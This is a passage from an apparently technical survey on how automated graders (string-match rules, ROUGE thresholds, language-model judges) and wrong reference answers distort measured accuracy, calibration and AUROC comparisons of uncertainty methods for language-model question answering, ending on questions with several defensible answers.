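The string rule did better on TriviaQA, where it agreed with people on 90–92% of answers. ChatGPT with GPT-4 scored 82.1% on TriviaQA under the rule and 90.2% under human judgement. On Natural Questions the gap was about twice as large, with scores of 61.8% and 78.8%. TriviaQA's lists of alternative names probably explain much of the difference. A simple rule can work reasonably well if the dataset stores enough accepted answers.

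### Agreement with people in later tests

Raw agreement can flatter a grader. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers wrong, and a grader marks everything incorrect. The grader agrees with people 90% of the time without having distinguished a single right answer from a wrong one. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

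Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same proportions of correct and incorrect verdicts but assigned them at random. In this example both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. *CLEV* (2025) reports that kappa reveals the weaknesses of BERTScore, whereas the language-model judges it tested were close to the majority verdict of human annotators.

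Santilli and colleagues collected four human verdicts on each of 450 answers, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, wrote the answers in short, complete sentences. Measured by kappa, AlignScore and a larger Qwen model instructed to judge the answers agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding scores agreed poorly with the annotators, and some showed no agreement beyond chance because their threshold gave nearly every answer the same label.

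The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. This may explain why earlier checks were more favourable. Kuhn and colleagues compared a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 with their own verdicts on 200 answers to TriviaQA and CoQA questions and found it highly accurate, but the answers came from an older model, OPT. Santilli and colleagues note that word-overlap scores were designed for systems trained to answer in the style of the dataset, and that chatbots given only a question may not follow that style.

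Ilia and Aziz found the same sensitivity in 2026. They hand-graded four small open models' answers to questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions, and measured how well each automated grader identified the answers that people accepted. On Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers, exact match was among the worst graders, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 was in the middle, and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was among the best, alongside GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B as judges. The order changed with the dataset and the model, so a threshold that works in one study may not work in another.

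Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that about 100 human verdicts for each pairing of a model and a dataset were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. A researcher could collect that many in a day or so, which makes the lack of checks in most papers hard to excuse. Where a single language-model judge is doubtful, they recommend averaging the verdicts of several, which gave them more reliable results. Averaging helps most when the judges make different mistakes.

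Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Two annotators in the study by Ilia and Aziz agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA, but 0.75 on ambiguous questions. Verdicts also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Santilli and colleagues told annotators to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues let annotators search for evidence and judge whether the answer was true. If the reference is wrong, annotators following Santilli's instructions should reject a true answer that those following Kamalloo's should accept. A grader's high agreement with people may therefore show only that it applies the reference answers faithfully.

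### Replies that confuse a language-model judge

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for weaknesses in the judge that OpenAI had supplied with SimpleQA. They collected answers from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times at a high temperature, so that its verdicts would vary. They then read the answers on which the ten verdicts differed most. Like semantic entropy, this method misses mistakes that never vary, and it doesn't show how common mistakes are. But it did reveal four kinds of reply that confused the judge:

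- Correct answers with extra information. One reply named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950, which contradicts the dates in the question.
- Numbers that are nearly right. Asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, a model gave 180. The reference answer is 200.
- Claims that the information can't be found. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, a model replied that it had found no such player in the main databases and suggested that he might have played at a lower level.
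- Soft refusals and hedges. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show gives no exact number, only that it was a very long time. The reference answer is 7.

When a reply contained extra information or a slightly wrong number, the judge's grades varied between correct and incorrect. For the other two kinds of reply, the grades varied on whether the model had attempted an answer, which affects any score that treats abstentions differently from mistakes.

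Haas and colleagues revised both the instructions and the reference answers. The old instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. The new references give an accepted range instead. Counts up to about 50 must still be exact, as must quantities that allow no approximation. Numbers from 51 to 10,000 usually get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference of 8,282 now has a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 is now correct rather than incorrect. With a 1% margin, Cannon's 180 stars would be clearly incorrect.

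The ranges make grading more consistent, but they also let some imprecise answers through. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the new judge accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. The old judge was too strict when it rejected an answer that was off by 46 visitors, but the new one would also accept a guess of 2.1 million, so a correct label no longer shows that the model recalled the figure. On the same 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%, with no change to the model.

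The revised instructions also tell the judge to grade only the part of a reply that answers the question. If a reply mentions several candidates, the judge grades the one it settles on. If it doesn't settle on one, it counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses. The instructions include more examples of other evasive replies that count as not attempted.

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 questions about Korean culture for *KoSimpleQA* and used GPT-4o as the judge. It tended to mark replies as not attempted, rather than incorrect, when they were irrelevant, were gibberish, or invented a reason for not knowing. For example, a model asked for the first non-Italian winner of a music award replied that no clear records existed, although the winner, the soprano Sumi Jo, is well documented. The researchers added such replies to the judge's instructions as examples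 of incorrect answers. The judge's agreement with experts on which of one model's replies were incorrect and which were not attempted then rose from 75% to 98%.

Part of this improvement came from a clearer definition. A claim that no records exist is false, so counting it as an error is reasonable, but a user who reads it also learns not to expect an answer. The reply about the Colombian footballer could count as an abstention under the instructions from Haas and colleagues and as an error under those from Ko and colleagues. On a test that deducts a point for each error, that choice changes the score by a full point. Abstention rates from benchmarks with different instructions are therefore not directly comparable, even when each judge follows its instructions perfectly.

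### Wrong reference answers

A better judge can't correct for a wrong reference answer. In Natural Questions, the reference answer to a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico is the K'iche', a Maya people who live mainly in Guatemala. Kamalloo and colleagues found that language-model judges did about as badly as exact match on questions that had wrong reference answers or could be read in more than one way.

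A judge that is allowed to overrule the reference answer using its own knowledge may accept falsehoods that it shares with the model it is grading. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference answer, Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, was correct.

Even carefully built datasets contain wrong reference answers. In OpenAI's audit of SimpleQA, a third trainer's answers disagreed with 5.6% of the reference answers, and OpenAI put the dataset's error rate at about 3%. The audit examined only the disagreements, so it would have missed any error that all three trainers took from the same mistaken source. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher.

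Haas and colleagues removed a larger share, 145 of 1,218 questions (12%). These 1,218 were left from SimpleQA's 4,326 after they dropped duplicates and balanced the topics. They compared the reference answers with the cited web pages and with answers from models that could search the web. For non-numerical answers, they corrected references if they could and removed questions that were ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, which left 1,117 questions. They then removed questions with numerical answers if the sources differed from the reference by more than 5%, which left 1,073.

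This doesn't mean that 12% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. Sources can conflict even when the reference is right, and the 1,218 questions were not a random sample. When Haas and colleagues chose which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong reference looks like a very hard question, so this kind of selection concentrates the faults. Suppose 3% of references are wrong, and at least one of the three models answers half of the sound questions correctly. Among the questions that all three appear to get wrong, the share with wrong references is then about 6%:

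$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.5} \approx 0.06$$

When researchers make a benchmark harder by removing the questions that models get right, the share of wrong reference answers among the remaining questions rises. The rise is larger when the models are better. If they correctly answer 80% of the questions whose reference answers are right, the share rises to about 13%. Researchers therefore need to check the reference answers again after selecting hard questions. Haas and colleagues made further manual checks on their final 1,000 questions.

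Some errors remained. One sample question in their paper asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and the reference answer is 33.7738. That is the city's longitude. Its latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Such errors are probably uncommon, since models with search tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, although a search can also lead a model to the same mistaken page.

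### The limit on measured accuracy

Wrong references put a ceiling on the accuracy that a benchmark can measure. Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and $e$ the share with wrong references. If the grader makes no other mistakes, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the reference, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e)$$

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time has a measured accuracy of $0.99 \times 0.97$, or about 96%. Even a perfect model can't score above 97%. The table shows the effect at three levels of accuracy.

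| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are really correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 60% | 58.2% | 4% |

The loss is never more than three percentage points, but it matters most where the model is nearly always right. If 1,000 answers have a true accuracy of 99%, 10 are real mistakes, and the grader also rejects about 30 correct answers. Most of the apparent mistakes in a study of the model's confident errors would therefore come from errors in the dataset.

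This also limits tests of calibration. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, and the grader marks 96% of them correct. The model appears slightly overconfident, but it could be perfectly calibrated if 3% of the references are wrong. The result would be the same if the model were right only 97% of the time and 1% of the references were wrong, since $0.97 \times 0.99$ is also about 96%. In that case the model would make three times as many mistakes as its confidence implies.

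To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know the rate of wrong references very precisely. OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA rests on 28 faulty questions in a sample of 1,000, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 2% to 4%. The estimate is also an average for the whole dataset, so it may not apply to confident answers. Models are most confident about well-known facts, and wrong references may be rarer for those.

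Errors in the reference answers limit how accurate a model's most confident answers can appear, even when its overall accuracy is low. A model that answers 60% of a benchmark correctly may still be almost certain of several hundred answers, and the limit applies to those. Large overconfidence is still easy to detect, because a 3% error rate in the reference answers can't explain why only 80% of answers given at 99% confidence are marked correct.

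Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by checking the confident answers that the grader marked wrong. In the example there are about 40 of these per 1,000, so one person could look them all up. This would not catch wrong answers that the grader accepted, so it could make the model look slightly better than it is. Checking a random sample of the accepted answers too would show how large that error is.

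## How grading errors distort comparisons of uncertainty methods

In the earlier example, the confidences of the six answers A to F run from 0.9 down to 0.3. A, B and D are correct, and the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the grader wrongly rejects A, the most confident answer, two answers count as correct and four as incorrect, which makes eight pairs. B ranks above C, E and F but below A, and D ranks above only E and F, so the AUROC falls to 5/8, or 0.63.

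If the grader wrongly rejects D instead, it accepts only A and B. The model has higher confidence in these two answers than in the other four, so the AUROC rises to 1. In each case, the grader made one mistake in six answers and the model's confidences stayed the same.

How much grading errors distort a comparison depends on which answers the grader gets wrong, as well as how many. Errors unrelated to confidence move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't change how the methods rank. However, a method gains an unfair advantage if the grader tends to reject correct answers that the method rates as uncertain, or to accept incorrect answers that the method rates as certain.

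### Random errors

Suppose a grader gives the wrong label with probability $p$, whatever the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With $p = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.82. A method with a true AUROC of 0.5 stays at 0.5, because its scores already carry no information about which answers are correct.

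Their derivation assumes equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. To drop that assumption, let $a$ be the share of truly correct answers among those the grader labels correct, and $b$ the share of truly correct answers among those it labels incorrect. AUROC compares one answer from each group, and there are four possibilities:

| Answer labelled correct is really | Answer labelled incorrect is really | Probability | Chance that the answer labelled correct has higher confidence |
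|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | $a(1-b)$ | AUROC |
| incorrect | correct | $(1-a)b$ | 1 − AUROC |
| correct | correct | $ab$ | 0.5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a-b)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

Santilli and colleagues derive the same result in a longer form. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by the factor $a-b$, which depends on both the model's accuracy and the grader. The table shows the effect of a 10% error rate.

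| Share of answers truly correct | $a$ | $b$ | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.9 | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

When the model gets 90 of 100 answers right, the grader wrongly rejects 9 of those 90 and rightly rejects 9 of the other 10, so half of the answers it labels incorrect are actually correct. A very hard dataset has the same problem. At 10% accuracy, half of the answers labelled correct are actually wrong, and the measured AUROC is again 0.70.

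Accuracies above 90% are common on the older datasets. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that four instruction-tuned models answered 92–96% of the answerable SQuAD questions correctly when given the passage. When a model makes fewer real mistakes, grading errors can make up more of its apparent mistakes, and for this reason alone an uncertainty method can appear to work worse on a stronger model.

Wrong reference answers have a similar effect. If 3% of the references are wrong and the model is right 99% of the time, all the answers graded correct are correct ($a = 1$), but so are about 75% of those graded incorrect ($b \approx 0.75$), and a true AUROC of 0.9 is measured as 0.60. For a model with 60% accuracy, the measured AUROC would be 0.88.

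Grading errors don't change the order of the methods as long as $a$ is larger than $b$, because they shrink every method's score by the same factor. This result is already known from research on classifiers trained on mislabelled data. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing, in 2015, that the classifier with the best AUROC on corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for errors that are more common in one class than in the other.

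That guarantee holds for averages over a very large dataset. In a real dataset, grading errors shrink the differences between methods, which makes them harder to detect. At 90% accuracy, a true gap of 0.10 between two methods becomes 0.05, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues add that any single set of random errors falls on particular answers, which may by chance favor one method over another, as A and D did.

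Random grading errors can reverse a ranking of methods by calibration error. Suppose a method gives 95% confidence to a group of answers, and 95% of them are correct. A grader with a random error rate of 10% will mark only 86% of the answers as correct ($0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1$), so the method will look overconfident. Another method that gave the same answers 86% confidence would look perfectly calibrated, although it is underconfident.

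### Errors that follow answer length

Real graders don't make errors at random. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length affects both graders and uncertainty methods. Longer answers tend to have lower sequence probabilities and lower ROUGE-L F1 scores. A long correct answer is therefore likely to get low confidence from the method and a label of "incorrect" from the grader, so the grader's mistake counts as a success for the method.

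An extreme case shows how much grading errors can distort a comparison. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them correct and half of them long, and a string rule marks every long answer wrong. The comparison is between a method that uses only answer length and one that identifies exactly which answers are correct.

| Answers | Number | Grader's label | Confidence based on length | Confidence based on the truth |
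|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 25 | correct | high | high |
| Long and right | 25 | incorrect | low | high |
| Short and wrong | 25 | incorrect | high | low |
| Long and wrong | 25 | incorrect | low | low |

With accurate labels, the length method would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the perfect method would have an AUROC of 1. With the string rule's labels, each method ranks the accepted answers above 50 of the 75 rejected ones and ties them with the other 25, so both methods score 0.83.

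To test whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD) and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the grader, using seven in all. They also tried answer length as a measure of uncertainty. It was competitive with the other methods under most of the string rules and embedding scores but came last under language-model judges. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed the most across graders.

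They could demonstrate this only for length, but they argue that any property that affects both the uncertainty method and the grader will distort comparisons in the same way. Rare words, for example, could raise a model's uncertainty and reduce its answer's overlap with the reference answer.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the AUROCs of uncertainty methods can change greatly when only the grader changes. It compares two graders on the same answers: ROUGE-L, at the usual threshold of 0.3, and GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open. EigenScore and eRank are computed from the model's internal states.

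| Method | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity from third to last. (The paper describes the fall in perplexity's score as 45.9%, but that figure divides the fall by the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE-L score, the fall is 31%.)

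The effect depends on the model and the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy over three datasets changed by only about 0.01. With Llama, the gap between eRank's two scores was 0.127 when the prompt contained only the question and 0.029 when it also contained five worked examples, which bring the model's answers closer to the style of the references.

Three annotators then checked each of 200 answers from Mistral. The judge agreed with them far more closely than ROUGE-L did, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.14. The annotators marked as correct about 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L had rejected. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers.

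However, answer length is sometimes a real sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports that the average length of a model's answers, and how much that length varies, can detect errors about as well as semantic entropy. When Ielanskyi and colleagues graded answers with a range of language-model judges, answer length was among the best three of 14 methods in 31% of their question-answering comparisons. This doesn't fit well with the study by Santilli and colleagues, where answer length came last, but they had asked for a single brief sentence, which probably left less room for rambling. If a model tends to ramble when it doesn't know the answer, a method that uses length deserves some credit. It is therefore better to fix the problem with a grader that ignores length than with uncertainty methods that ignore it.

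### Choosing a favourable grader

If the grader affects the order of the methods, a researcher can promote a method by choosing a grader that favors it. To measure how much this could matter, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grader and settings that best suited each of 14 methods, and counted how often the method then ranked among the top three. They compared this with how often it ranked there when they averaged the results from many language-model judges.

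| Method | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Plain entropy | 0% | 19% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. Perplexity, which looks mediocre under the average of judges, could pass for one of the better methods.

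A research team could get the same result without cheating, by trying a few graders and reporting the one under which its new method makes sense. Even with a single grader, the score required to count an answer as correct can change how methods rank. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on 11,322 TriviaQA questions and graded the answers with ROUGE-L. Sequence probability had a lower AUROC than the other methods at thresholds below 0.2 and a higher one at thresholds above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose between these settings.

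Software defaults can also cause grading errors. ROUGE-2 and BLEU score an answer by comparing runs of consecutive words in the answer and the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations return zero if either the answer or the reference is shorter than the longest run they compare, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so BLEU gives nearly every answer a zero, including answers identical to the reference.

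### What happens with human labels

Checking grades against human labels would catch many of these problems, but few researchers do it. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers from one large archive of language-technology research, covering work up to March 2026. Only six (9%) used human labels, and in seven the grader could not be identified.

Ilia and Aziz then compared how uncertainty methods rank under human and automated grading, a comparison most papers leave out. Their hand-graded answers came from four small open models (two Llama and two Qwen) and covered 100 questions each from TriviaQA, the unambiguous part of AmbigQA and its ambiguous part. For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, first using the human labels and then using each automated grader.

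They sorted the graders into good, medium and poor by how well each identified the answers that the person had accepted. The table shows the graders' results for the methods that were best and worst under human labels, averaged over the pairings.

| Labels from | AUROC of the truly best method | AUROC of the truly worst method |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good graders | 0.74 | 0.58 |
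| Medium graders | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Poor graders | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Poor graders can make the worst uncertainty method outscore the best one, as they did on average for Qwen2.5 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions. By human labels, the best method was semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the model's main answer, and the worst was plain entropy. With poor graders, semantic confidence ranked sixth on average and plain entropy close to first, with an AUROC of about 0.96 instead of the 0.67 it got with human labels.

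The formula for random errors predicts some of this. Random errors move scores towards 0.5, and scores far above 0.5 move more than scores close to it, so the best methods should fall furthest. Chance probably contributes too, since the highest score on only 100 answers is likely to be partly luck. But random errors would also lower the worst methods' scores towards 0.5, and those scores rose to 0.70 instead. The poor graders' errors must therefore have been related to the uncertainty scores.

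Answer length may again link the grading errors to the uncertainty scores. Plain entropy was the worst method in nine of the 12 pairings. Ilia and Aziz computed it by counting how often each exact wording appeared in ten samples. Longer answers can vary in more ways, so they tend to look more uncertain. Exact match and strict word-overlap thresholds also reject longer answers. Poor graders didn't hurt every good method, and they raised the score of sequence probability or its length-normalised form in the three pairings where one of these was truly the best method.

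The exact figures may be unreliable because a very strict grader may accept only a handful of 100 answers, and an AUROC based on so few can take extreme values. A second person also graded the answers for two of the pairings, with similar results.

Ilia and Aziz found that a grader's agreement with people only roughly predicts how well it ranks uncertainty methods. Graders that were about equally good at identifying correct answers produced rankings that differed widely in how closely they matched the human ranking. For example, two of the best graders of Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers were ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1, whose errors seemed to count mostly against stated confidence, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose errors seemed to count mostly against sequence probability. The explanation is the same as in the six-answer example, where wrongly rejecting A or D gives the grader the same accuracy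 but puts the error in a different place.

### Language-model judges and shared errors

Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, which make fewer errors than string rules and depend less on length. Ilia and Aziz's results partly support this. Under good graders, most of which were judges or well-tuned similarity scores, the method that was actually best ranked between first and second on average, but its AUROC could still fall noticeably. The stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.92 by human labels and about 0.81 under good graders. A judge can therefore reveal large differences between methods but may misrank methods that perform similarly.

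A special risk arises when the same model grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty score. If the model has learned a falsehood, it may grade the false answer as correct and also give it a high P(True), so the grading error makes P(True) look more accurate than it is. Santilli and colleagues raise this concern but expect the effect to be small because judges rarely make mistakes.

In Ilia and Aziz's study, Llama 3.1 8B wrote some of the answers and was also one of the judges. When it wrongly accepted one of its own answers, that answer tended to have a high length-normalised probability, which would unfairly favour the method that uses this probability to measure confidence. The study doesn't establish that the shared model was the cause, but using a different model as the judge is an easy precaution.

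A probe is trained on correctness labels. If the same judge labels both the training and test answers, the probe can learn that judge's grading patterns, including its mistakes, and score higher for predicting them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a safeguard in which Qwen2.5 32B labels the training answers and Llama 3.1 70B labels the test answers. This prevents a probe from benefiting from errors specific to one judge, but the two judges can still make the same errors, and both rely on the same reference answers.

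### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues use several models as judges, calculate an AUROC from each judge's labels, and take the mean. The judges ranged from 7 billion to several hundred billion parameters, with different prompts and temperatures. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC was as high as 0.04, about as large as many of the differences that papers report. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it only slightly further. Judges write only a word or two per answer, so all the grading cost about $40.

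The halving is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers estimated it by drawing scores at random from a fixed pool of 14, and the average of four random draws always varies half as much as a single draw. The figure measures how much the judges differ from each other, so it can't reveal a bias they all share.

Averaging AUROCs across judges does not undo the shrinkage towards 0.5. Suppose three judges each have a random error rate of 10%, the model is right 90% of the time, and a method's true AUROC is 0.9. The measured AUROC is about 0.70 with each judge, so the average is also about 0.70. If the researcher instead takes the majority verdict on each answer, and the judges err independently, the error rate falls to 2.8% and the measured AUROC rises to 0.82. Averaging is enough to rank methods, but a majority vote gives a better estimate of their true AUROCs.

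Disagreement between judges also helps identify bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most were faulty. One asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and the stored answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "(Wild) cat". Another asked for the Canadian-born actor who played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted alternatives included "County of Sutherland" and other names for a part of Scotland.

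### Tasks that a program can check

Researchers can avoid most grading errors by choosing tasks where a program can verify the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench and COLLIE, which don't require comparing the model's output with a reference answer. In BigCodeBench, the model completes a piece of Python code and a set of tests determines whether it works. In COLLIE, the model writes text that must meet stated constraints.

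COLLIE also made it possible to test the judges, because the correct verdicts were known. Most judges ranked the uncertainty methods poorly. Only the largest judge, with instructions adapted to the task, produced a ranking that correlated with the one based on the correct verdicts. A text can satisfy all of COLLIE's constraints and have nothing in common with the reference, which makes it harder to judge than a name or a date. The result therefore probably understates how well judges do on factual questions.

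Such tasks have the drawback of measuring something other than factual recall. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere. EigenScore and sequence probability did well on code, for example, where outputs are long. Being unsure whether code runs also differs from being unsure of a date, so a method's good result on code is weak evidence about how it would do on factual recall. Multiple-choice questions stay closer to factual knowledge and allow exact grading, but the options change the task.

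### Scores that need no threshold

Huang and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the threshold between correct and incorrect. They call an uncertainty method rank-calibrated if answers with lower uncertainty have higher quality on average. The grader can return any similarity score, and the method's own scale doesn't matter either, so entropies and percentages can be compared directly. Let $r(u)$ be the average quality of answers with uncertainty $u$. The rank-calibration error is

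$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{U}\Bigl|\,P\bigl(r(U') \ge r(U)\bigr) - P\bigl(U' \le U\bigr)\Bigr|$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are the uncertainties of two answers drawn independently. An answer among the 10% least uncertain should also be among the 10% with the highest expected quality, and the error measures how far the two positions differ. It is 0 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 if uncertainty has no relation to quality.

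In practice, Huang and colleagues sort the answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size and compare each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by quality. Suppose four bins, from least to most uncertain, have average quality scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The first and last bins are in the right place. The middle two are each one place off, out of a possible three, so the error is $(0 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 + 0)/4$, or about 0.17.

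The measure ignores how much quality changes between bins. Average quality scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 would give a perfect error of 0, although knowing the uncertainty would barely help a user. The measure should therefore supplement AUROC or PRR (which can also work without a threshold).

Removing the threshold also leaves the grader's other biases in place. A ROUGE-L F1 score, for example, still falls as an answer gets longer. In the researchers' results for Llama 2 Chat on TriviaQA, sampled at temperature 1, sequence probability had the lowest error of five methods (0.014) when they measured answer quality with an embedding score. When they used METEOR, a word-overlap score, sequence probability had an error of 0.049 and two other methods did better. They had no human labels to show which ranking was right.

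### A small sample with human labels

Human labels remain the most direct check, even if a researcher can collect only about 100 for each model-dataset pair. Ilia and Aziz recommend using such a sample to compare rankings of the uncertainty methods, as well as to measure how often the grader agrees with people.

A sample of this size can't settle close contests between methods by itself. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, and the margin is wider if the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The sample is more useful for finding out what kind of errors the grader makes. A researcher can take the answers that people accepted and compare the confidence of those the grader rejected with the confidence of the rest, then do the same for the answers that people rejected. If there is no clear difference for any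 method, the errors are close to random. The sample then also provides estimates of $a$ and $b$, which the researcher can use to correct the AUROCs from the full dataset:

$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.5 + \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5}{a-b}$$

For example, a measured AUROC of 0.70 with $a - b = 0.49$ implies a true value of about 0.91. If one of the methods gives clearly lower confidence to the wrongly rejected answers, this correction would be misleading, and the researcher would need a better grader.

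Checking a grader in one study doesn't validate it for others. Ilia and Aziz call it a gamble to borrow a grader because it worked in a published paper. How a grader's errors affect a ranking depends on which uncertainty methods are compared, so a grader that didn't distort the ranking of seven methods may still inflate the score of an eighth.

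## Questions with more than one defensible answer

Some questions have more than one defensible answer, so a grader can apply a correct reference answer exactly and still reject a good reply. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. If a dataset stores only Holloway's name, the grader marks "Johansson" wrong, even if the model knows both films.

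Answer ambiguity of this sort arises in at least four ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Why there are several answers | Example | Defensible answers | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question leaves out who or which one | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Holloway, Johansson | Ask which film |
| The answer changes with time | Who is the prime minister of Japan? | Whoever holds the office on a given date | Give the name and the date |
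| Several answers are valid | Name one part of the fire triangle | Heat, fuel, oxygen | Give any one of them |
| Sources conflict | How long is the Nile? | Several published lengths | Report the disagreement |

Real questions often combine these ambiguities. "Who is the richest club in the championship?" is a Google search from Natural Questions. It leaves out the championship and the year, and "richest" could refer to revenue, profit or assets.

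Being unsure of an answer because of missing knowledge is different from being unsure what a question means. "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has one answer, and a model that is unsure of it should look it up, hedge or decline. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) points out that missing knowledge calls for search tools or a better model, while an unclear question calls for a clarifying question or abstention. Knowing more about films doesn't help a model determine which film a user had in mind. Time-dependent questions are a partial exception to this distinction, because a model can't have learned about changes that happened after its training data ends.

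More knowledge can even make a model less certain. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film will say "Johansson" every time, while one that knows both films has a reason to hesitate. Tang and colleagues therefore separate the set of all correct answers to a question $x$, written $W(x)$, from the correct answers that a particular model can produce:

$$M(x) = \{\, y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

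In practice, $M(x)$ includes only answers with more than a negligible probability. If it has two or more members, the model should recognise that choosing one leaves the user's meaning unsettled. If it has one, the model has no alternative to offer, and if it is empty, the model has no correct answer to give. In the experiments, larger models produced more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set on average.

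### Datasets built around several answers

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) used 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions without the Wikipedia pages. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question, then rewrote the question once for each answer so that only that answer fitted. For example, "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?" could ask for cities, counties or a general area, and one rewritten version asks which cities. More than half of the questions were ambiguous, often because they didn't identify a particular event, person or thing.

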